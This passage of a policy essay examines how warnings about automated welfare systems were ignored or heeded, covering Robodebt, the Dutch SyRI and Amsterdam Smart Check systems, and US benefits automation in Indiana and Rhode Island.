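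Victoria Legal Aid, Economic Justice Australia, the Council of Single Mothers and their Children, and the #NotMyDebt campaign also tried to warn the government, without success. Ministers and officials answered critics in the press with prepared lines. Tudge also used personal information about recipients who had complained, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. That must have made other recipients hesitate to go public.

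Taylor knew the system from the inside, but that didn't help her much. She emailed Campbell directly on 25 January 2017. That same day, Campbell wrote to staff about misrepresentations in the media and assured them that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Averaging continued despite warnings from both Taylor and ACOSS, an outside group.

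### The tribunal and the legal critics

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. From 2016 its members set aside some debts because income averaging could not show what a person had actually earned. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal held that the practice was unlawful for this reason. Human Services did not appeal, and a senior manager later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct.

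The department corrected the debt in each such case and kept averaging everybody else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a lawyer with a similar client would not know that the argument had already succeeded. The law required the government to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The Royal Commission pointed out in its overview that Human Services should have either asked Social Services to consider an appeal or changed its practice.

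Lawyers also criticised the scheme in public. Peter Hanks, a barrister, did so at a conference on 20 July 2017, while a Human Services lawyer in the audience emailed summaries to Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel. Musolino sent Campbell an account that evening, but neither sought independent legal advice. In April 2018 Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article subtitled "Debts Without Legal Proofs or Moral Authority".

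Officials at Social Services who already had doubts about averaging used Carney's article, and a tribunal decision that relied on it, to get approval for legal advice from the firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft advising that the law did not allow the department to determine benefits by averaging. Social Services paid the invoice, but the draft never became a final opinion and nobody gave it to the minister. The officials who agreed with Carney could not stop the scheme, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

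### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry was probably the best chance to stop the scheme early, because the Ombudsman could ask for documents that campaigners would never see. But the Ombudsman could only recommend changes and had to rely on the two departments for much of the evidence.

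On 6 January, the acting head of Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging and learned that the department had never obtained any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request, out of concern that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Scholars call this strategic ignorance. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 advice. It supported averaging as a "last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced the opinion.

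Social Services gave the Ombudsman the new opinion and withheld the old one, from 2014. When the Ombudsman's staff asked again, it handed over both and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax figures, although the original proposal had already included this. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, both by leaving out the 2014 advice and by claiming that the process had changed.

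The Ombudsman also bore some responsibility. By March 2017 the office had both the 2014 advice and the minute in which Morrison was told that legislation would have to change, but it chose not to question the scheme's legality. In April it reported many technical faults but accepted that the system calculated accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited this report against journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee, which left outsiders worse off than if there had been no inquiry.

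Human Services had also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme. The consultants had almost finished a critical report when work on it stopped, and the department paid for it without receiving it. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had made that decision. The anti-corruption body later examined this episode and the halted legal advice, and found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

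The Ombudsman returned to the scheme's legality in a section of a draft report in early 2019. Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, asked the Ombudsman to remove the section and wrote on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman did so five days later. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised that averaging had no legal basis in a case then before the court. Leon did not correct her earlier statement, which the Royal Commission called misleading.

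### What finally ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt on 4 February 2019, and Human Services recalculated it five days later. After the solicitors' advice in March, the department could either defend income averaging before a judge or use other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, in the hope that this would end the case. It chose the second option, as it had at the tribunal.

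The solicitors had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser, about averaging in general. Human Services took five months to send the question. In June a second recipient, Deanna Amato, went to court, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

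Even then the government moved slowly. Stuart Robert, the minister, did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. Leon said Robert replied that "legal advice is just advice", though Robert did not recall the conversation. On 19 November Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The government then settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income data could not establish a debt.

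The Solicitor-General's reasoning was much the same as that of the Social Services lawyers in 2014. ACOSS, the tribunal, Hanks, Carney and Clayton Utz had each put forward some version of it since. Averaging therefore stopped in 2019 because of the lawsuits, not because of a better argument. The lawsuits obliged the government to get an opinion that it could not shelve, and they meant a judge might soon have declared the practice unlawful for everyone. No judge had yet ruled against it when Robert gave the order to stop.

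The legal advice fits the timing of the scheme's end much better than disappointing savings, another possible explanation. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the scheme delivered an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Officials could see well before 2019 that the savings would fall short, and they continued anyway.

### Repayment and findings against officials

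Recipients started a class action on the day of Robert's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on one of its main claims, and ministers then promised refunds. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, a total that overlaps with the refunds and cancelled debts.

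The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and it was confident that there were other such deaths. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, reluctantly decided against recommending a compensation scheme. She thought it would be too complex and proposed higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS's *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, to settle a renewed claim by members of the class action.

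Findings against individuals took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in April 2024 to take no action. The NACC reopened the matter after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. On 11 March 2026 it announced that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell, Musolino and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer either case to prosecutors, because key admissions made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

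Morrison's conduct remains in dispute. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the NACC's findings clear him of that allegation.

### The Royal Commission's recommendations

Several recommendations would block the specific ways officials avoided bad news. Departments should include in budget proposals any legal advice on whether legislation is needed. They should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on social security, and officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the budget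 process and Ombudsman measures.

The Royal Commission's most useful recommendations for outsiders concern automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which departments would explain their automated systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make "business rules and algorithms" available to independent experts. A separate body would monitor and audit the systems. If the averaging rule had been published in early 2015, any welfare lawyer could have tested it on the case of a person who earned wages in 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13. The lawyer's objection might still have been ignored, as warnings were after 2016, but it would have come before the debts were issued.

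The Royal Commission also recommended that departments consult the main advocacy groups before they change the social security system. In its *Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), ACOSS had gone further and asked that people who use a system help design it, together with outside experts. The Australian Government accepted the recommendation on consultation and listed it as "ongoing".

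Progress on automated decisions has been slower. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that "nothing has changed" on either the legal framework or the monitoring body. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is more positive about the wider reforms. He thinks they protect individual rights better than before and may help with large-scale harm, though nobody has yet tested that. He doubts that they do much about the more powerful structural causes. Holmes argued in the preface to the 2023 report that any safeguard in the public service will depend on the will of the government of the day.

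## Why was one Dutch welfare-fraud system launched against advice and another stopped after a pilot?

The officials behind Robodebt kept its central rule from people who would have objected. The Dutch government was far more open about SyRI, a system for finding welfare and tax fraud. It asked two expert bodies for advice, published its answers to their objections, and went ahead anyway in 2014. A court ended SyRI in 2020. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a risk score for welfare applicants, although a panel it had consulted had told it to stop. The city ended Smart Check itself after a few months of live use, which makes the city appear to have listened to advice.

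### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and labour inspectors pool their records to look for fraud, often in a single neighbourhood. The decree that governed it, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014), sets out the procedure. A data bureau replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared each person with a risk model, a set of warning signs fixed in advance. The signs included a sudden jump in someone's wealth, and people on benefits living at the same address while registered at different ones. The bureau then restored the names of those who matched, and government analysts decided whom to report as worth investigating. The agency that received a report still had to establish that the person had broken a rule.

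The bureau had already done this work for several years without a specific law, so the advice came after the system's first use but before the government gave it a legal basis.

### The objections and the government's answers

The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills and decrees, reviewed the bill in December 2012. The Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013), a parliamentary paper, prints the council's advice alongside the government's replies. The council found the system's stated purpose broad and vague, since it covered fighting "misuse" and "related abuses" across social security, labour law and tax. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, requires that citizens be able to foresee what the government might do with their data, and the council found that they could not.

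The council also pointed out that a person can have two traits associated with fraud and still be unlikely to commit it. For example, if 3% of claimants commit fraud and a certain profile triples the risk, 91 of every 100 people who fit the profile have not committed fraud.

The government deleted "related abuses" and replaced "misuse" with unlawful use of public money. Advisers who offer an easy alternative should expect the decision maker to take it, as the government did on the statistical point. The council had asked for either a stricter test than "raised risk" or concrete examples in the explanatory notes. The government added the examples and recorded the advice as adopted.

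The council saw the detailed decree in May 2014, when the law was already in force. The draft listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, tax, housing, education, pensions and debts. In *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (Staatscourant, 2014), the council complained that one could hardly think of any personal data the list left out. It wanted the minister to cut the list to what was necessary and to exclude data older than a certain age. It also suggested telling people afterwards that the system had flagged them, since an innocent person would never think to ask whether it had.

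The Data Protection Authority advised the government not to submit the decree as drafted. It wanted officials to specify in advance, as far as possible, which data they would select, and to explain why the processing was proportionate.

Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, made some substantive changes to the decree. It now limited health-insurance data to whether a person was insured, and it contained the rules for the register of flagged people. On the Data Protection Authority's advice, it also required officials to destroy, within about a month, data on people they did not report. But the final list still had 17 categories of data, one of which, "detention data", had a new name. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2014), Asscher endorsed the principle of selecting data in advance but said the selection would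 differ from project to project. He refused to notify flagged people individually, because it would take too much effort and would show "calculating citizens" how to adapt their behaviour.

Both bodies were outsiders invited to advise, and neither had veto power. Asscher followed their advice on several safeguards. He acknowledged their main objection, that the system was too broad, but did not act on it. The Dutch government later called SyRI a good example of grounding data analysis in law, and noted that it had created the separate legal basis on the Data Protection Authority's advice. Australian ministers had similarly used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt to deflect other critics.

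### Why a court stopped SyRI

SyRI achieved very little. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that five municipalities asked for an analysis in the system's first five years, and officials carried out only two. The newspaper de Volkskrant found in 2019 that SyRI had uncovered no new fraud. Freedom of information requests by the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten revealed that officials had mainly used it in low-income neighbourhoods.

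The decree required agencies to report back on each project within 20 months so that analysts could improve the risk model, but it did not specify any result that would end the system. In 2017 the ministry decided to keep the risk models secret, so outsiders could criticise SyRI in principle but could not test it. One warning sign the government described in court was low water use, which could mean that a claimant was really living with someone else, or that the household was frugal or the meter was broken.

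Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and other organisations sued the state in early 2018. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation did not strike the fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. According to the judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, one reason was that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

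The ruling supports what the advisers said about Article 8, but it is weaker evidence of harm because SyRI was hardly used. It also left the government free to try again, since the court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim. Within three months the government introduced a data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI".

### How Smart Check scored an application

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm to find fraud in the benefits scheme, had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, many of them from migrant families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Smart Check, and their main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s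 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

In the existing process, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the initial screening, so that the city would open fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find a problem. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

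The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. In its simplest form it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

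score before conversion = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here x₁ might be the applicant's assets, and f₁ is the curve that gives the points for each level of assets. Everyone starts with b points. The software converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1, and Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56. An official can see how much each input added or subtracted, which is impossible with most machine-learned scores. But the model can still learn an unfair pattern, because its curves come from past cases.

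The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas in normal work they flagged only about 7% of people, so the training group was unusually suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted the labels were open to interpretation, so they might also have contained the caseworkers' own prejudices.

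### Four ways to measure bias

For the original model, Lighthouse Reports obtained error counts for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They give four measures of bias:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

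The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last. When it flagged a Dutch person, it was more often wrong.

This happens because the labels differ between the groups. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of applicants with nothing to investigate, about 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch. With that gap, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't be equal on all four measures. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a sensible choice for a city worried about harm to innocent people, but it did not settle whether the model was fair.

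The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

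### The reweighting and the live pilot

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. It corrected the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose caseworkers had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, and 45 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as five sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, each set adds up to 50. For the Western applicants, the 45 count for more and the other 55 for less, so that each set also adds up to 50. The model is then less likely to treat traits that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that someone is worth investigating.

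On test data this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in how often a flag was wrong, the last measure in the table, grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

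The live pilot followed in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry on Smart Check, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates the live use from June to August. The software scored nearly 1,600 applications. A staff member checked each flag before anyone opened a full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

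This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. It was supposed to reduce investigations but mostly increased them, and Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The model had been trained on such a suspicious group that its flagging threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have removed the new bias, whose cause is less clear.

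An account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable to the model. It says the final evaluation found that the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. Privacy law kept the individual records closed, so Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals that the city calculated for it. It saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

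The pilot may not have been enough to determine whether the model was biased against women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone. A 22% gap would then mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one in five pilots. The city had promised a fair model, but it had no proof either that the model was fair or that it was biased against women.

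### What the critics had warned

The Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city. Officials presented Smart Check to the panel in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected that using inputs such as year of birth would be discriminatory, and that the city was using people's data without enough openness or democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure roughly fits with caseworkers flagging 7% of applications and more than half of the investigations finding nothing.

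The city then removed age and other inputs that might introduce bias, and took more care over personal data, but it continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, so officials could cite advisers who disagreed with the panel.

Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years when the plan arrived in February 2023. He wrote to officials that reweighting could reduce bias against migrants as a whole but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this unfairness would be hard to detect. The result for parents supports the general logic of his warning, but the part about migrant women remains untested because the city released error counts for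 only one trait at a time.

Elected city council members heard about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them.

### Did Amsterdam heed the warnings?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city council discussed the evaluation in February 2024, held a technical session in March and agreed on 17 April to end the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the Participation Council played a "crucial role" during development, and the city council's concerns at the end reflected those of the Participation Council.

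The city heeded the part of the warning about the model's inputs. The panel named age as a problem, the city removed it, and the account of the project links the removal to the panel's warning. The city acknowledged the demand to stop but continued for another 20 months after the letter and tried the model on real applicants.

The pilot's results are a much better explanation for why Smart Check ended. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been "very difficult to justify" continuing after a pilot that had found enormous bias. The panel's main objections did not depend on test results, and they had not stopped the project in 2022. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, since the public register already described how staff would monitor the model after a successful pilot.

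De Zwart's influence is harder to rule out. In early November 2023, a few weeks before the decision, de Zwart advised the city and its council to end the project because it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment. Groot Wassink officially gave a very similar reason, that the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. But de Zwart had made much the same argument before the pilot, to no effect. The change since then was that the city had its own results.

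The critics probably did make it politically riskier to ignore those results. Groot Wassink expected other parties to "rightly" attack a biased system, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the project ending "as political pressure mounted". The childcare scandal must have added to that pressure. SyRI's advisers gave their warnings years before the scandal, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the two systems came from the pilot and how much from the changed political climate.

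### Was the pilot worth trying?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought so. The city's attitude was to "see if it was going to work". De Koning and others on the team wanted another 12 months to refine the model, and they could fairly argue that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process that the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model had wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

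The critics reply that a pilot could not settle their main question. De Zwart grants that the city used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend, but thinks judging people by data about past behaviour is "fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the caseworkers discriminate and says the panel had always said so. IJmker asks what else the city could have done with the money, an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Zwart would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it.

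A pilot can test a forecast that a model will be biased or will flag too many people, but it can't show whether the city has the right to screen every applicant's data to find the 3% who commit fraud. A good result might have made it easier to dismiss people who thought the city had no such right.

There is a strong case for using a pilot to answer the factual questions, provided that the decision maker is really free to stop the project. Robodebt also had a pilot with bad results, but a manager stopped the brief that would have reported them, and the government had already counted the savings in its budget. Amsterdam had much less money at stake and had decided in advance that bias would end the project. It had also given its code and documents to journalists, so a bad result would have been hard to hide.

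The city could still have tested the reweighted model more safely by running it on several months of new applications without consequences for anyone, as it had done with the first model on past applications. This would have taken investigators some time, but the city would probably have found the bias before the model affected real applicants.

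## What did outsiders foresee about automated benefits systems in the United States?

Amsterdam's model only screened applications, and the city stopped it after a short pilot. American states have replaced the whole application process for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), so one fault can affect hundreds of thousands of people. The federal government pays for most of these benefits and reviews the states' plans. Its agencies are only partly outsiders because they control some of the money, but in both Indiana and Rhode Island they let the state decide whether to launch.

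### Indiana's preview in Texas

Texas tried a similar plan before Indiana did. In 2005 it signed an $899 million contract with a group led by the consulting firm Accenture, whose call centres would handle applications previously made at local offices. The Center for Public Policy Priorities, a research group in Austin, had objected that the plan relied on huge staff cuts and unpaid help from charities. It also doubted that elderly and disabled people could manage online applications, and asked for careful testing first. Mannix, LaCheen and colleagues (2008) tell the story from the advocates' side in *Public Benefits Privatization and Modernization*, since their organisation was helping critics in these states.

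The system started in two Texas counties in January 2006. It mistakenly listed some 27,000 children's coverage under the state's children's health insurance as expired, and more than half of callers hung up, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States stumble privatizing social services* (2006). Texas suspended the expansion within months and ended the contract in March 2007.

### How Indiana's system turned people away

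Mitch Daniels, Indiana's governor, signed a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM in December 2006. Under the old system, a caseworker looked after a set of families and guided them through the forms. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes a new system in which people applied online or by phone and software put each task in a queue for whichever worker was free, so they spoke to someone different every time they called. Company staff collected the documents, while state employees still made the final decision on eligibility.

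The software therefore didn't calculate who deserved benefits. People could still lose their benefits because of it, since staff often treated a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, which was enough for a denial. The notice didn't explain what was missing, so applicants couldn't tell when the company had lost a document.

Democrats on the State Budget Committee questioned the plan two weeks before Daniels signed it (Kusmer, 2006, *Budget unit questions Daniels' plan to privatize benefit programs*). Federal agencies approved it but still had concerns (Smith, 2006, *Privatization plan still concerns U.S.*). The most specific objections were about staffing, and two critics raised them in March 2007, about seven months before the first counties switched over. Dave Warrick, who ran the state workers' union, thought Indiana risked repeating Texas's mistake by letting too many experienced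 caseworkers go. Celia Hagert of the Austin group doubted that the state could hire them back in an emergency: "You just can't plan for what your work force is going to do" (Indiana Daily Student, 2007, *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch*).

That month Tom Harkin, who chaired the US Senate's agriculture committee, also wrote to the Department of Agriculture, which oversees food stamps. Federal law requires public employees to decide who gets them, and Harkin argued that the few remaining state staff would rubber-stamp the companies' recommendations. The department rejected his argument because Indiana had assured it that state staff would interview applicants. Its own reviewers later found that state staff had not interviewed some applicants.

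Indiana acted on some of the warnings. It guaranteed the departing caseworkers jobs with the contractor, which Texas had not done, and wrote a more detailed contingency plan when the Department of Agriculture asked for one. Zach Main, a state official, argued that Texas "took too big a bite of the apple" by installing a new computer system at the same time, whereas Indiana was only outsourcing the collection of documents. This was a real difference, much like the differences Ofqual found between its model and Scotland's. But people in Texas had also been unable to get through to call centres, whose staff were badly trained, and Indiana was about to depend on call centres too.

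Officials also had a reasonable case for change. Daniels described the old system as full of errors, fraud and waste, although Wu and Meyer note that its food stamp error rates were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan. *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the savings at $500 million over ten years and accused the union of protecting its membership. The union did have an interest, but its point about staffing could be checked without trusting its motives. Florida also seemed to be a success worth copying. It had moved its applications online with 40% fewer staff and won an award from Harvard's Kennedy School in 2007, though legal aid lawyers there were reporting tens of thousands of abandoned calls a month.

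### The damage in Indiana

Indiana switched 12 counties to the automated system in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. Unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Call-centre workers were so far behind that they sometimes recommended denying an application early to make it look as if they were working on time. One woman with terminal cancer missed a phone interview because she was in hospital, and she lost her benefits even though she rang to explain.

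Wu and Meyer measured the effect by comparing the counties that switched with the 33 that never did, leaving out the two most populous counties. They found that a year after the switch, enrolment was 15% lower in food stamps, 24% lower in cash assistance and 4% lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. IBM blamed unexpected events, including the economy, but the recession hit both groups of counties.

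The three programmes differ so much largely because of how often people have to renew. If a tenth of renewals go wrong, a programme with one renewal a year loses 10% of its people annually, and a programme with two loses 19%. Indiana's Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year, while families on cash assistance renewed every six months and had to report every change of income in between.

Recipients who dropped out at renewal were on average poorer, less educated and more often disabled than other recipients, which suggests they still needed help. The fall in enrolment alone doesn't show that eligible people lost benefits. Among new applicants, the system deterred the better-off. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower four years after the system ended.

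In 2008 the Department of Agriculture told Indiana that applications in the first region were taking longer and recommended a delay. Mitch Roob, who ran the state's welfare agency, told Government Technology that flooding had already halted the expansion in June and that the agency had planned to wait anyway. "We're in no hurry," Roob said. "It's a 10-year contract." The recommendation may have contributed to the pause, but the record doesn't show that it did. The state formally halted the rollout in January 2009. That October Daniels cancelled the contract and conceded that replacing caseworkers with call centres "just didn't work", according to *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). The state gave a new $638 million contract to ACS, the subcontractor that welfare advocates blamed for many of the problems.

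### Rhode Island's launch against federal advice

Rhode Island's warning is easier to assess because it appears in letters dated days before the launch. The state had hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace its old systems with a single one, called UHIP or RIBridges. This one did calculate eligibility. It checked an applicant's details against other records and decided whether the person qualified for food stamps, Medicaid, cash assistance or child care. It also issued payments for several programmes. If the records disagreed, or had not transferred properly from the old systems, a worker might be unable to finish the case.

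Rhode Island had already postponed the launch once, from July 2015. In June 2016 the state delayed it another 60 days for training and a pilot, following federal recommendations, according to the Rhode Island Executive Office of Health and Human Services' *Executive Office of Health and Human Services (EOHHS) Announces September Launch* (2016). This delay counts as heeding a warning, at least on timing.

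On 2 September, Kurt Messner, a regional administrator at the Food and Nutrition Service, the Department of Agriculture agency that runs food stamps, wrote to Melba Depena Affigne, the head of Rhode Island's Department of Human Services. He pointed to several "high-level defects" in the software, unprepared workers and the lack of any procedure for resolving conflicting data. He forecast reduced access, delayed applications, late benefits and more payment errors, and told the state that it would proceed "at its own risk". A second letter, on 6 September, called the changeover plan "inadequate and unacceptable". The system went live on 13 September. Government Technology's *Federal Regulators Warned RI Not to Launch United Health Infrastructure Project* quotes both letters and the state's reply that federal officials had expressed concerns "but at no time did they instruct us to stop the launch".

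The reply was accurate, but it treated anything short of an order as permission. The Food and Nutrition Service also had limited financial leverage. By April 2017 the system and the linked health insurance exchange had cost $402.3 million, according to the Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *UHIP/RIBridges and HealthSource RI Project Costs* (2017). Federal grants covered 86.9% of that, but the food stamp programme's share was $2.5 million, or 0.6% of the total cost. Most of the rest came through federal health funding. After the launch the service refused to pay for $805,197 of the work.

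### Why Rhode Island went ahead

State officials cited the "success" of early pilots, but the Department of Agriculture disputed that success, The Public's Radio reported. The officials also expected to save about $16 million in the first partial year, and the state had laid off staff in anticipation. Deloitte's reports showed every major function as "green", according to the Rhode Island government's *UHIP Report*, and the state's director of information technology signed off on that basis.

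The state had also hired CSG Government Solutions to check the project independently. The auditor found that CSG had "repeatedly highlighted" deficiencies and that it was not clear what the project's leaders had done about them. But CSG's headline ratings were mild, and an executive who read only those would have learned little. In *Monthly IV&V Assessment* (Riippi, 2016), CSG raised its rating of the risk to quality from low to moderate in September, the month the system failed, while congratulating the project on meeting its launch date.

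According to the same assessment, testers had found and fixed some of the live system's faults during the pilot, but not all of the fixes made it into the live version. People suffered from those faults as a result.

Governor Gina Raimondo said in February 2017 that she would never have let the project go forward if she had known the facts in September. The state's review found that senior leaders, including her own staff, had not been fully informed. So the federal warning reached the head of the department but perhaps not the governor, who had the clearest power to stop the launch. It seems fair to count the warning as acknowledged only. Anyone in the administration who asked what the food stamp regulator thought could have seen the letters.

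### How Messner's forecast turned out

All four forecast harms occurred. In the first weeks, the state had trouble making about 29,000 deposits to elderly, blind and disabled people, and it failed to top up some food stamp cards. By February 2017, nearly 15,000 applications were pending. Linda Katz, who was following the effects for a local research institute, told The Public's Radio that some people went without medication and others moved into nursing homes because nobody had approved home care.

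The ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group, sued in December 2016. The following August, a lawyer in the case said that about half of eligible households were still not getting food stamps on time. A judge appointed a special master to oversee the state's repairs. Almost three years passed from the start of the lawsuit before the state had processed 96% of applications on time in 11 months out of 12.

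A federal letter in 2018 listed both food stamps that the system had improperly cut off and benefits to households that didn't qualify. The auditor found that caseloads had grown because the system failed to remove ineligible people, which cost the state money it had expected to save. In 2012 the plan put the project's cost at $118 million. By 2019 InsuranceNewsNet was reporting $617 million, though the project had also grown in scope.

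Colorado had ignored an even plainer warning in 2004. Its officials had promised not to launch a new benefits computer system until it processed 98% to 99% of cases accurately. Mannix and colleagues report that it processed 63% accurately in the pilot. Counties that had taken part called the launch "unacceptable", and a coalition of legal aid groups and service providers asked for a delay. When the state refused, advocates sued two days before the launch. The judge let the launch proceed, then in December ordered the state to clear its backlog and process benefits on time. The accuracy target did not stop the launch because nobody outside the project could enforce it.

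### Michigan and Arkansas: no early warning found

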